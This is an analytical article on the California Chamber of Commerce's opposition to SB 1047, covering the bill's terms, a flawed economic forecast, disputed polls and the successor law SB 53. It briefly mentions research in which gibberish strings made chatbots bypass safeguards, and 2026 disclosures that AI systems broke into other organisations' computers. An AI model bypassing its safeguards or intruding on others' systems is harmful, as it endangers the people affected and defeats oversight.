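# Criticism of the California Chamber of Commerce's lobbying on AI bills

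## The California Chamber of Commerce and the fight over SB 1047

The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) is the largest general business lobby in California. In 2024 it led a coalition of trade associations against SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, that would have required developers of the most expensive artificial intelligence (AI) models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. CalChamber has opposed many AI bills since. Critics, including Wiener, the advocacy groups that proposed SB 1047, and commentators, dispute its account of that bill and its warning that regulation will drive AI companies out of the state. Many of them, however, were responding to OpenAI, venture capital firms or "industry" at large rather than to CalChamber.

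CalChamber traces its roots to 1890 and says its members provide a quarter of California's private-sector jobs. Two other groups have similar names. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce is a separate, national lobby. Chamber of Progress is a tech-industry group that also opposed SB 1047, but with its own letters and arguments. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), listed it and CalChamber as separate opponents.

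CalChamber does much of its lobbying in writing. A policy advocate on its staff writes to legislators, usually on behalf of other associations too. Before a vote of the full house, the coalition sends a "floor alert", which lists a few arguments for voting yes or no. If a bill it opposes passes, it writes to the governor asking for a veto. On SB 1047 the advocate was Ronak Daylami, a lawyer who, according to her CalChamber biography, had previously been chief consultant to the Assembly's privacy committee, which heard the bill in June 2024. Opposition is often a starting point for negotiation. CalChamber's *Final Status Report* (2024), which lists bills with its position and the outcome, records that it dropped its opposition to a pesticide bill after amendments narrowed the bill. When a group offers from the start to drop its opposition in return for amendments, its position is formally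 called "oppose unless amended".

CalChamber publishes lists of the bills it most wants to stop. It used to call these bills "job killers", and since 2025 it has used "cost drivers" for bills that it says raise costs. During the SB 1047 campaign, it also released a poll of voters and an August 2024 analysis by the firm Encina Advisors, which contains the fullest version of the prediction that AI companies would leave California.

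### What the final bill required

FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), lists ten amended versions of SB 1047 between March and August 2024, so an objection that applied to the April text could be out of date by September. The provisions below come from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the version that both houses passed.

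The bill applied to "covered models". Until 2027, a model was covered if its training both took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and used computing power that cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A model made by fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) was also covered, but only if the original model was covered and the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), estimated that training the most advanced models of mid-2024 had taken roughly a tenth of the computing power in the main threshold. From 2027, a state agency could change the computing thresholds but not the dollar thresholds, which rose with inflation. A company that built a product on another firm's model without fine-tuning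 it on that scale was not a "developer" and had none of a developer's duties.

Those duties concerned "critical harms":

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- the same scale of harm from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does what would be a serious crime if a person did it;
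- other harms of comparable gravity.

The definition excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harms that the developer's model did not cause or "materially enable".

Before training began, the developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, build in the ability to carry out a "full shutdown", and adopt a written safety and security protocol. The protocol had to state how the developer would test for critical harms and when it would shut the model down. The developer also had to publish a redacted copy of the protocol. A full shutdown covered training runs, models and modified copies under the developer's control, but not copies that other people had downloaded and were running themselves.

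The bill required the developer, before release, to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. It prohibited release if an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm remained. From 1 January 2026, an independent auditor had to check compliance every year. A senior executive had to sign an annual statement to the Attorney General, and the developer had to report safety incidents within 72 hours of learning of them.

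When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the bill required the operator of a large computing cluster to record the customer's identity, payment method and business purpose, and to assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. The operator had to keep the records for seven years and be able to cut off the customer's computing resources. The bill also barred developers from silencing or punishing employees who took safety concerns to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, and it required an anonymous internal channel for complaints. Contractors' staff had similar protection. The bill also provided for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups, but only if the Legislature funded it.

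Enforcement fell mainly to the Attorney General. For a first violation, the maximum civil penalty was 10% of the market price of the computing power used to train the model, and for any later violation it was 30%. For a model at the $100 million threshold, those maximums were $10 million and $30 million. These penalties applied only where a violation caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The Attorney General could also seek damages and court orders, and the bill did not limit court orders to those cases. Cluster operators and auditors faced fines of at most $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for any later one, with a $10 million cap on the total for related violations.

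### How the bill changed before it passed

The April version was much stricter in form. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, a developer had to decide before training whether it could rule out dangerous capabilities. If it found that it could, it had to certify this under penalty of perjury to a new regulator, the Frontier Model Division. CalChamber objected that nobody could be certain enough to do this, and that developers who tried risked criminal liability.

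By June the bill let developers claim an exemption if they could give "reasonable assurance" that a planned model was safe. CalChamber called this a catch-22, because a developer cannot test a model it has not trained. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the complaint and agreed that the exemption was confusing, but it responded by abolishing the exemption and applying the duties to every covered model. The committee also quoted CalChamber on the shutdown rule, and rewrote that rule to exclude modified copies beyond the developer's control.

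The largest set of changes to the bill came in August. The Assembly Appropriations Committee approved them on 15 August, they went into the text on 19 August, and the Assembly amended the bill again on 22 August. Nathan Calvin listed the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. The official digests at CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) include a change missing from his list, an earlier start for audits.

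| Subject | Before August 2024 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for developers | "Reasonable assurance" against critical harm | "Reasonable care" |
| Annual compliance filing | Certification under penalty of perjury | Signed statement to the Attorney General, with no new criminal liability |
| Regulator | New Frontier Model Division, with a five-member board | Existing Government Operations Agency, with a nine-member board to approve its rules |
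| Civil penalties for breaking the safety rules | Possible without any harm | Only after harm or an imminent threat |
| Fine-tuning threshold | Computing power only | Computing power and a cost above $10 million |
| Specific tests | Detailed before training | Recorded before release |
| Safety protocols and audit reports | Sent to the regulator | Public, with redactions |
| Independent audits | From 2028 | From 2026 |
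| Access to models and cloud computing | Uniform public price list | No pricing rule |

Most of these changes loosened the bill, but the audit date and the publication rule tightened it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) writes in *Guide to SB 1047* that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was behind many of the August changes and had offered to support the bill if Wiener amended it. Wiener said the amendments did not give everyone everything they wanted but had "addressed core concerns from industry leaders", THE Journal reported in *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024). CalChamber sent its floor alert on 23 August and its veto request on 6 September, so both should be judged against the amended bill.

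### Sponsors and opponents

In California, the "author" of a bill is the legislator who carries it, and a "sponsor" is an outside group that proposes it and campaigns for it. SB 1047 had three sponsors with different concerns. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund focused on catastrophic risk. Its sister organisation, the Center for AI Safety, had organised a 2023 statement in which hundreds of AI experts and executives ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Encode Justice, now called Encode, represented young activists. Economic Security California Action was worried about market power. It told the Senate Judiciary Committee that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to cloud computing and large models, and it defended the pricing rule that Wiener later dropped. Other supporters included the state council of the Service Employees International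 Union, some small AI firms and safety research groups, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

Thirteen other organizations joined CalChamber's request for a veto of SB 1047, including the tech associations TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association, the National Venture Capital Association, and the chambers of commerce of Los Angeles and San Diego. Some of the bill's registered opponents were from fields far removed from frontier AI, such as the California Land Title Association and the Flasher Barricade Association, which both appear on the June list from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

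Other companies opposed the bill in their own name. OpenAI wrote to Wiener on 21 August, arguing for federal rules instead of "a patchwork of state laws" (Los Angeles Times, *AI safety bill passes California Legislature*, 2024). The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) and the startup incubator Y Combinator had campaigned against the bill earlier that summer. Wiener's best-known public letter, in which he complained of "inaccurate, inflammatory statements", was a reply to those two firms (Fortune, 2024).

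Opposition to the bill also came from outside the corporate world. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the U.S. House of Representatives, called it "well-intentioned but ill informed". In *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, Chamber of Progress collected objections from people including Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI research groups Fast.AI and Answer.AI; Quintin Pope, a machine-learning researcher; and Jon Askonas of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. In June, two digital rights groups, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Oakland Privacy, held a middle position of "support if amended".

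### CalChamber's case

The coalition set out its mature case in CalChamber's *Floor Alert* of 23 August and, in more detail, in its *Request for Veto* (2024) of 6 September. It said that it supported AI safety but that the bill was fundamentally flawed and the August amendments had made only minor changes. It argued that AI risk is a global matter that calls for national rules, and that the federal government was already acting through an executive order, voluntary commitments from companies and new draft guidance on testing. It wanted California to regulate harmful uses of AI, not the technology itself. Its main legal objection was that a developer would be liable for whatever third parties did with modified versions of its model, and it said no company could release a large model openly on those terms. It called the customer checks and the "kill switch" intrusive and likely to push customers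 away from American cloud providers. It found "critical harm" and "reasonable care" too vague, and it thought computing power a poor measure of danger, since a cheap model could do harm and escape the bill entirely. It said that startups, small businesses and academics would suffer too, because they depend on access to the latest models. It also argued that investment would move from California, home to 35 of the 50 leading AI companies, to other tech hubs, which would cost the state tax revenue and help countries with looser rules. The coalition asked Newsom for a veto and said that it would support an executive order or a different bill the following year, perhaps one based on the federal guidance.

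### From introduction to SB 53

The dates and votes for SB 1047 are those in FastDemocracy's record.

- 7 February 2024: Wiener introduces SB 1047.
- 21 May: the Senate passes it, 32–1.
- 15 August: the Assembly Appropriations Committee approves it with the major amendments, 11–3.
- 28 August: the Assembly passes it, 48–16.
- 29 August: the Senate accepts the Assembly's changes, 30–9.
- 29 September: Newsom vetoes it, objecting that it set strict standards for large models without regard to how risky their use was, as quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. CalChamber thanks him and offers to work on future legislation.
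- June 2025: an expert group that Newsom convened after the veto publishes its final report.
- 29 September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53, Wiener's narrower successor, which the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), presented as a response to that report.

SB 53 kept SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations, published safety plan, incident reports to the state, whistleblower protection and CalCompute, but it applied the full set of duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), it required no independent audits and capped civil penalties at $1 million, whereas SB 1047 had set them as a share of training costs. SB 53 also dropped the requirements for a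 shutdown capability and customer checks, and the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. CalChamber's listed position in September 2025 was "oppose unless amended".

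## The prediction that AI companies would leave California

CalChamber published Encina Advisors' six-page analysis of SB 1047, *Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills* (12 August 2024), on one of its websites. Encina concluded that "substantial portions" of California's AI-related industries "will cease operations or will move out of state" because of the bill. CalChamber repeated this conclusion in an alert titled *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy, State Industry Leadership, Study Concludes*, but left out Encina's remark that the industry is so new that the losses are difficult to quantify.

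### The Encina report's argument

Encina's case rests on three premises: California has more to lose than anywhere else, SB 1047 would leave companies unsure of their liability, and other American states would be attractive places to move to.

The evidence that California has the most to lose is broadly solid. Encina counted 32 Californian companies on Forbes's 2024 list of the 50 most promising private AI companies. It also cited data from Crunchbase, which tracks startup funding, showing that Bay Area startups raised $27.4 billion in 2023, or 52.6% of the world's AI startup funding. Some of the supporting figures are less reliable. Encina wrote that the 32 companies had received 91.1% of all AI funding worldwide, but this looks like their share of the money raised by the 50 listed companies. It also put the Bay Area's share of American AI job postings at 59% and, in the next bullet point,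 the whole of California's share at 15.3%. Those numbers come from different datasets and cannot both describe the same market. CalChamber used only the 59% figure in its alert.

On liability, Encina relied mainly on a question-and-answer page by a16z, which was campaigning against the bill. On that page, a16z asked whether the $100 million threshold included researchers' salaries, data purchases or earlier training runs. Only computing power counted in the final text. Encina also repeated a16z's warning that growing computing power would push startups' models over the bill's computing threshold, but a model also had to pass the cost threshold, which cheaper computing makes harder to reach. Encina also cited research in which strings of unreadable text made chatbots bypass their safety protections, and inferred that developers might be unable to affirm that no unreasonable risk remained.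 This argument is better because it concerns the large developers that the bill covered.

The report also predates the August amendments, which eased the liability rules. CalChamber's alert mentions a statement that Nancy Pelosi made on 16 August, so CalChamber was still promoting the analysis after a committee had approved those changes.

Encina's only statistic on the appeal of other states was that American startups received 73 cents of every dollar invested in AI in 2023. It reasoned that companies could move to existing hubs elsewhere in the country more cheaply than they could move abroad. But the 73 cents include California's share, and by Encina's figures most of that money went to the Bay Area. This gives companies a reason to stay, because leaving would take them away from the largest concentration of AI investment in the world.

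Even if all three premises were true, they would not show that companies will leave. Encina did not survey any firms or model whether relocating would cost them less than complying. It named no company that planned to go and no earlier law that had driven an industry out of a state. It did not say how many companies "substantial portions" meant or when they would leave. It included a page on AI's economic promise, with forecasts from Goldman Sachs and McKinsey, which helps show how much California could lose but not how likely that loss is.

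### Errors in the tax and jobs figures

Encina reported that the state's revenue from taxing capital gains grew from $7.6 billion to about $17.6 billion in the decade to 2023, and called this a 32% increase. The correct figure is 132%. CalChamber's alert contains the same mistake. The error understates the growth, so it did not help CalChamber's case, but it suggests that nobody checked the calculation.

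A bigger problem is that the $17.6 billion figure for 2023 was a forecast made when the year had barely begun. Encina cited the State of California's *Revenue Estimates* in the 2023–24 budget summary, and CalTax's *State Budget* (2023), a taxpayers' association's account of that budget, is dated 13 January 2023. According to CalTax, Newsom blamed the budget's lower revenue projections largely on a roughly 50% drop in income tax from capital gains. In May 2024, three months before Encina's report, the State of California's *Revenue Estimates* lowered the estimate of gains that taxpayers had realized in 2023 to $137 billion, 12% less than in 2022.

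Capital gains revenue also swings too much for a comparison of two years to show much. The State of California's *Revenue Estimates* for the 2022–23 budget put it at $2.3 billion in 2009, $10.4 billion in 2012 and a projected $25 billion in 2021. Encina's $17.6 billion is 69% above the 2012 figure but 30% below the 2021 projection. Encina acknowledged that AI companies produced only part of this revenue but did not estimate how much.

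Its jobs figure has a similar weakness. The 111,259 "AI jobs", with average pay of $215,968, are all the Californian jobs in the official industry category 541715, which covers research and development in the physical, engineering and life sciences apart from nanotechnology and biotechnology. (The report misprints the code as 514715 in several places.) Encina chose this category because it includes companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, but it also includes laboratories that have nothing to do with AI and leaves out AI staff at companies in other categories. Encina calculated that these workers paid about $1.86 billion in state income tax, assuming they all filed as single people. California would lose that sum only if every job in the category disappeared.

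### CalChamber's letters and OpenAI's letter

CalChamber made a milder claim in its own lobbying. In its veto request, the coalition predicted only that investment would move to other tech hubs. That could happen without any company leaving, for instance if a San Francisco developer built its next laboratory in Texas.

In its letter to Wiener, OpenAI (2024) warned that the bill would lead "world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state". The warning about companies came from Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from San Jose, whom OpenAI quoted with approval. She saw "a real risk" that companies would incorporate elsewhere or not release their models in California. OpenAI did not say that it would do either. *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger* (Brice, 2024) nevertheless reported that OpenAI had claimed companies would leave.

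### Wiener's reply

The best-known reply to the prediction that AI companies would leave California came from Senator Scott Wiener, who was answering OpenAI, not CalChamber. In *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), a press release his office issued on 21 August, the date of OpenAI's letter, he called the prediction a "tired argument". He pointed out that the bill applied to any company doing business in California, wherever it had its headquarters, so moving away would not avoid compliance. He added that the tech industry had made the same prediction about California's data privacy law and that it had not come true.

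His point about jurisdiction is also a strong answer to Encina, which expected companies to relocate to other American states. A developer that moved to Texas but kept its Californian customers would have paid for the move and still had to comply with SB 1047.

It does not address Lofgren's other worry, that a company might stop serving California. A developer could have escaped the bill by withholding a model from the state. That would have meant giving up a large market, since California has the world's fourth-largest economy, according to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom. But because the bill had a wide reach, withholding a product would have been a more effective way to avoid it than moving.

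It also does not deal with investment. If liability follows a developer everywhere, investors may put less money into large models wherever they are built, and some projects may close, which was half of Encina's prediction. However, this would affect a Texan developer with Californian customers as much as a Californian one, so it gives little support to CalChamber's claim that the money would move to other tech hubs, unless companies there were willing to give up the Californian market.

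The prediction is harder to assess for founders who have not yet chosen a location. SB 1047 would have given them no legal advantage in starting elsewhere if they meant to sell in California, and very few new companies would have been near the $100 million threshold. But founders may also react to what the state might do next. In an example about tax rather than AI law, *California wants to tax billionaires* (Sataua, 2026) reported that Emil Barr, a 23-year-old millionaire based in Ohio, cancelled a move to San Francisco partly because he feared that a proposed tax on billionaires would lead to broader wealth taxes.

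The privacy-law precedent is weaker than the point about jurisdiction. Wiener's press release gives no figures for what happened after that law passed and does not identify the companies that had threatened to leave. SB 1047 also differed from the privacy law, which governs how businesses handle personal data, because it could have stopped a developer from releasing its main product. The precedent is a reason to distrust the industry's warnings in general, but it cannot show how developers would have responded to SB 1047.

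Some researchers at leading AI companies also dismissed the prediction. They spoke to the journalist Garrison Lovely for an article in The American Prospect about a CalChamber poll whose question repeated the claim that companies would leave. They scoffed at the idea that companies would change their behaviour to avoid the bill. One called an exodus "bullshit" and another "complete nonsense". The researchers were anonymous, and researchers do not usually decide where a company has its headquarters, so their remarks are a useful sign of opinion within the companies but not evidence of the companies' plans.

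### California's AI industry since 2024

Encina's prediction depended on SB 1047 becoming law, but Newsom vetoed the bill. No company had to choose between complying and leaving, so later events cannot directly confirm or refute the prediction. Even if Newsom had signed the bill, the prediction would have been hard to disprove because it gave no number or date.

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is a weak test of the prediction. Its duties and penalties are much lighter than those in SB 1047, so it gives companies far less reason to leave. A month after it took effect, Wiener said it was too soon to judge the law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*. Companies may also doubt that the law will last. President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to set up a task force to challenge state AI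 laws, according to *Artificial Intelligence and California's Future* (Fan, 2026), a policy brief from the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, a business association.

The data allow a test of a looser idea, that California's general direction on AI regulation was already pushing the industry out. The Legislature passed 16 AI and privacy bills in 2025, by Fan's count. The table below compares Encina's baselines with later figures. The count of companies comes from AIxploria's *Forbes AI 50 2026*. The funding figures come from a report by Crunchbase and the conference organizer HumanX, as described in HumanX's *AI Investment Doubles to $211B as Bay Area Cements Role* (2026) and TechBriefly's *Mega deals dominate AI landscape with 163 billion in 2025* (2026). The later figure for job postings comes from Newsom's office, the layoff data from Fan, and the capital gains data from the State of California's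 *Revenue Estimates* of May 2026.

| Measure | Encina report | Later figure | Comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Californian companies in Forbes's AI 50 | 32 (2024) | 33 (2026) | Yes, though 20 of the 50 were new in 2026 |
| Bay Area share of global AI startup funding | 52.6%, $27.4 billion (2023) | About 60%, $126 billion (2025) | Roughly: Crunchbase has since raised its 2023 world total |
| Bay Area share of global AI funding deals | 16.6% (2023) | 22% (2025) | Roughly, for the same reason |
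| California's share of US AI job postings | 15.3% (2023) | 15.7% (2024) | Yes, but only one year apart |
| Jobs | 111,259 in a broad research category (2023) | About 73,500 layoffs across the tech sector (2025) | No: different industries, and layoffs are not total employment |
| Capital gains | $17.6 billion in tax (forecast for 2023) | $287 billion in gains before tax (2025) | No: gains before tax were $131 billion in 2023 |

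The exact size of the change in the Bay Area's share of AI funding is uncertain because the sources give different totals, but none of them shows the share collapsing. Encina's percentages imply that AI startups raised about $52 billion worldwide in 2023, but Crunchbase now puts the total at $65 billion. Encina's $27.4 billion for the Bay Area would be 42% of that total, although Crunchbase may have revised the Bay Area's figure too. For 2024, The Real Deal's *Bay Area captures 52% of global AI funding* (2025) gives the Bay Area nearly $70 billion out of $134.6 billion, using data from the property firm JLL and the research firm PitchBook. The Crunchbase report puts the 2024 world total at $114 billion.

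A few very large companies also dominate any measure in dollars. According to Gil's *Unicorn Market Cap 2026*, the Bay Area held about 91% of the value of generative AI "unicorns" (private companies worth at least $1 billion) at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for $677 billion of the $778 billion that established generative AI unicorns gained that year. Dozens of small startups could leave without changing those totals much. Deal counts would show that loss better, and the Bay Area's share of deals rose. Twenty companies joined the Forbes list in 2026 and California's total hardly changed, so new Californian companies were replacing the ones that dropped off.

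Jobs data are the least favourable evidence for California. Fan writes that the state's tech sector has shed jobs since mid-2022 and that California accounted for 43% of American tech layoffs in 2025, while Texas led the country in tech job growth in 2024. The decline began more than a year before Wiener introduced SB 1047, and it covers the whole tech sector, not just AI. California kept a large lead in AI job postings. Between 2023 and 2024, Texas's share of the national total rose from 7.9% to 8.8% and New York's from 5.3% to 5.8%, slightly larger gains than California's.

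AI-related stock gains had added about $11 billion to California's tax collections by November 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Stock Gains Boost California Revenue by $11 Billion* (2025). CalChamber's newsletter also reported $11 billion in higher-than-expected income tax in *Legislative Analyst Details State's Fiscal Outlook, Budget Problem* (2025). These figures are poor evidence of where companies are located, because a Californian who sells shares in a Texas company still owes California tax on the gain.

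The revenue may not last either. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *The 2026-27 Budget* (2025) warned the state not to count on continued exuberance about AI. In May 2026 the state estimated that a sustained market fall of more than 20% could leave revenue $15 billion to $20 billion below forecast. A loss like that would not mean that companies had moved. Stock market listings by OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX could bring in billions more, but *California expected a tax bonanza from AI IPOs* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that modern pay arrangements limit the windfall. For example, some employees have already sold shares and paid tax on them.

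### Who has left, and why

No clear case has emerged of an AI developer leaving California because of SB 1047 or SB 53. Fan worried that SB 53 could cause a "flight" of computing-heavy research to less regulated regions. Fan wrote that Florida, Arizona and Nevada were trying to attract AI companies, but gave no example of a company that had moved.

The prominent departures of 2026 involved wealthy individuals and a proposed tax. Proposition 40, a measure on the November ballot, would have imposed a one-time 5% tax on most of a billionaire's wealth, including stakes in companies. Burleigh (2026), in *As Sergey Brin, Larry Page and the ultra-rich flee California*, reported that billionaires, including Google's two founders, were leaving as the vote approached. Palmer Luckey, co-founder of the defence technology company Anduril, opposed the tax but stayed. Sinkewicz (2026), in *Meta agrees to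 let Mark Zuckerberg remain in California*, reported that Zuckerberg considered leaving but agreed to stay after Meta arranged to help cover a possible tax bill with non-voting shares.

In December 2026, *As AI swallows San Francisco, emerging VCs find refuge* (Robbins, 2026) reported that newer venture capital managers had closed more funds in New York than in the Bay Area for the first time in 20 years. Robbins presented New York as a refuge from AI's dominance of San Francisco, not from California's laws.

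Voters rejected Proposition 40 (Kaplow, 2026, *California voters defeat billionaire tax proposal that divided Democrats*). But they approved a separate tax on high incomes at the same election (Hwang, Yu and Kuang, 2026, *Tax the rich — sometimes. California voters sent mixed signals with ballot measures*). If AI founders or investors leave in the next few years, it will be hard to tell whether AI regulation or tax was the reason unless they say why.

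## Disputes over what SB 1047 required, what voters thought and how urgent it was

Critics also disputed CalChamber's description of SB 1047, on which its economic warnings depended, and accused it of misleading voters in a poll. Its claim that the threats were not imminent came under new scrutiny in 2026, when AI companies disclosed that their systems had broken into other organisations' computers.

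### Small startups and liability for misuse

In its floor alert of 23 August 2024, CalChamber told Assembly members that SB 1047 was "not limited to large developers" and that developers would be liable for "any potential harm" caused by models that other people built from theirs. It compared this to making the designer of a powerful engine guarantee that nobody would ever put it in a dangerous car, then holding the designer "automatically liable" for the results.

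The first claim is wrong about who had to comply. A startup that spent $5 million on computing power to train a model would have had no developer duties under the final bill, so it would not have needed a safety protocol, audit or shutdown capability. The same would have been true if it had spent the $5 million fine-tuning a large developer's model, because the cost threshold for fine-tuning was $10 million. A large developer that spent $200 million training a model with more than 10^26 operations would have had all the duties. It could have faced a penalty of up to $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one, but only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat.

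The Brookings commentary *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) called the claim that SB 1047 applied directly to startups and academics potentially the most widespread misrepresentation of the bill. Its examples came from the Stanford researcher Fei-Fei Li, a16z and Chamber of Progress, not from CalChamber. Wiener (2024) also disputed the claim in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, his reply to Zoe Lofgren, a member of Congress who had written to him opposing the bill.

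CalChamber's worry about access to the most capable models was better founded than its headline. The $100 million threshold did not remove the problem, because if a large developer decided that publishing its model was too risky, a startup could not download and build on it. The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development, still had this worry when the bill reached Newsom.

Brookings conceded that a jury might decide that releasing a dangerous model without restrictions was not reasonable care, because committed users could strip the safeguards from the leading open models of the time in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. But it added that existing negligence law might already impose a similar standard, in which case the bill would have changed little. House Science Committee Democrats worried that if only a few large firms had to comply, those firms might influence the regulatory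 process to protect their dominance.

CalChamber's claim about liability was also exaggerated. The California Legislature's final text covered critical harms, such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage, not "any potential harm". CalChamber objected that the definition included automated phishing campaigns, but a campaign would have counted only if it did damage on that scale. The bill would have required developers to take reasonable care, not to guarantee safety. A court would have considered the quality of a developer's safety protocol, whether the developer followed it and how it compared with competitors' protocols.

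The model also had to cause or "materially enable" the harm. Calvin, writing for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, explained that a developer would not be liable if a malicious user could just as easily have built the dangerous model from scratch. He was describing the August amendments and was not responding to CalChamber.

Part of CalChamber's objection remains valid. It gave the example of a third party who fine-tunes a model on data about chemical or nuclear weapons that the original developer never used. The developer could have been liable if it had not taken reasonable care against that kind of modification and its model made a material difference to the resulting harm. CalChamber asked whether releasing a model could ever be reasonable if the developer could not eliminate such a risk. Under the bill it could, because release was banned only where the risk was "unreasonable", but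 no court had yet decided what that meant for an advanced AI model.

Read literally, SB 1047's definition of a "covered model derivative" included a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, although much cheaper changes could remove a model's safeguards. This supports CalChamber's complaint that the bill was unclear, but not its claim that liability was automatic.

CalChamber's newsletter was less accurate than its floor alert. On 23 August, CalChamber (2024) told readers that the bill required a "positive safety determination" before training, carried criminal penalties and created a Frontier Model Division. All three were gone from the text by 19 August. In the floor alert, issued the same day, CalChamber acknowledged that the perjury provision had changed. The newsletter's first sentence about the bill closely matches one in an industry coalition letter of 8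 May, which the software trade association SIIA (2024) published, so CalChamber may simply have reused an old summary.

Other opponents made a similar case without these errors. R Street's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* credited the bill's supporters with making amendments in good faith, but objected that it still regulated the development of models instead of their misuse. That is a policy disagreement that the wording of the thresholds cannot settle.

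Three weeks before the veto, CalChamber complained to Newsom that the bill would not cover cheap but dangerous models, though it was not asking him to regulate smaller models. Newsom made a similar point in his veto message. Scott Alexander, a blogger who supported the bill, doubted in Astral Codex Ten that anyone actually held this opinion.

### CalChamber's poll

Just before the final votes in August 2024, CalChamber publicised a poll in which 46% of respondents opposed SB 1047 and 28% supported it. The polling firm Bold Decision surveyed 1,005 likely voters online from 9 to 12 August, and Rosenblatt (2024) reported the results for the firm in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*. According to The American Prospect, the poll appeared in Politico's California newsletter before CalChamber published the full results.

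Respondents read that the bill would create a state agency "to determine how AI models can be developed", and that small startups might have to pay "tens of millions of dollars in fines" if they did not carry out "orders from state bureaucrats". They also read that "some say" such "burdensome regulations" could drive companies, investment and jobs out of the state. They were then asked for an opinion "given everything you just read". The question did not mention safety tests, weapons, cyberattacks or any other reason for the bill.

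The preceding question made the bias worse because respondents read about a large gain in jobs just before they were asked about losing them. They read that experts, whom Rosenblatt did not name, estimated AI could create up to 11 million jobs in California within five years, and were asked how important it was for the state to lead the industry. Eleven million is about 99 times the number of "AI jobs" that Encina counted in its analysis for CalChamber that month.

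The claim about small startups was already false when Bold Decision ran the poll. Wiener's 11 August letter to Lofgren describes the $100 million threshold, which meant small startups could not face such fines.

The claim about a new agency had more basis. The bill still included the Frontier Model Division on 12 August, although the division was meant to oversee compliance, not to decide how companies could develop AI. The Assembly Appropriations Committee approved removing the division three days later, and Fortune (2024) reported the change on 26 August. By the final votes, CalChamber was promoting voters' reactions to an agency that was no longer in the bill. A Board of Frontier Models remained, but it would have approved rules written by an existing agency.

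Rosenblatt's summary also went beyond his data. He wrote that voters expressed "great concern" that laws such as SB 1047 would hamper innovation and hurt jobs, but none of the five questions he published was about this.

Wiener called the question in CalChamber's poll "the most over the top, manipulative push poll question I've ever seen" and said that it described "a made-up bill no one is authoring". Teri Olle, director of Economic Security California, one of the bill's sponsors, called it "questionable at best and devious at worst", and pointed out that even this wording had not produced a majority against the bill. A Democratic strategist with no connection to the bill told The American Prospect that the question was badly biased. CalChamber's Denise Davis replied that the wording came directly from the bill, and pointed to its text on financial penalties. That text does allow very large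 fines, but not for small startups, and phrases in the question such as "burdensome regulations" and "state bureaucrats" did not come from the bill.

Bold Decision's poll asked a leading question, which makes the result nearly useless as a measure of what Californians thought of SB 1047. But "push poll" is not quite the right term for it. Pollsters usually reserve that term for campaigns that contact very large numbers of voters to spread a message under the pretence of a survey, and Bold Decision's sample was of normal size for a real poll.

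### The supporters' polls and the joint poll

The supporters' polls were also one-sided. David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024), which the Center for AI Safety Action Fund commissioned, found 77% support for the bill. Its question described safety tests and "reasonable safeguards" against catastrophes such as biological weapons, but included no argument against the bill and did not mention its costs.

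Economic Security Project Action, a co-sponsor of the bill, used almost the same description in a national YouGov poll, *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024). It advertised the result in *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024). The 80% came from a second question, on whether Newsom should sign or reject the bill, and the published results show no "not sure" answers to it. When respondents could say they were not sure, 78% supported the bill. Because the poll was national, neither figure measures what Californians thought.

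The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that favours regulation, ran several polls. Its July 2024 poll is the most useful for judging CalChamber's argument because the question included the warning that companies would leave. According to the Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), the question first presented supporters' arguments about cyberattacks and biological weapons, then opponents' arguments that the bill would create red tape, push companies out of California and hit small developers hardest. Respondents supported the bill by 59% to 20%.

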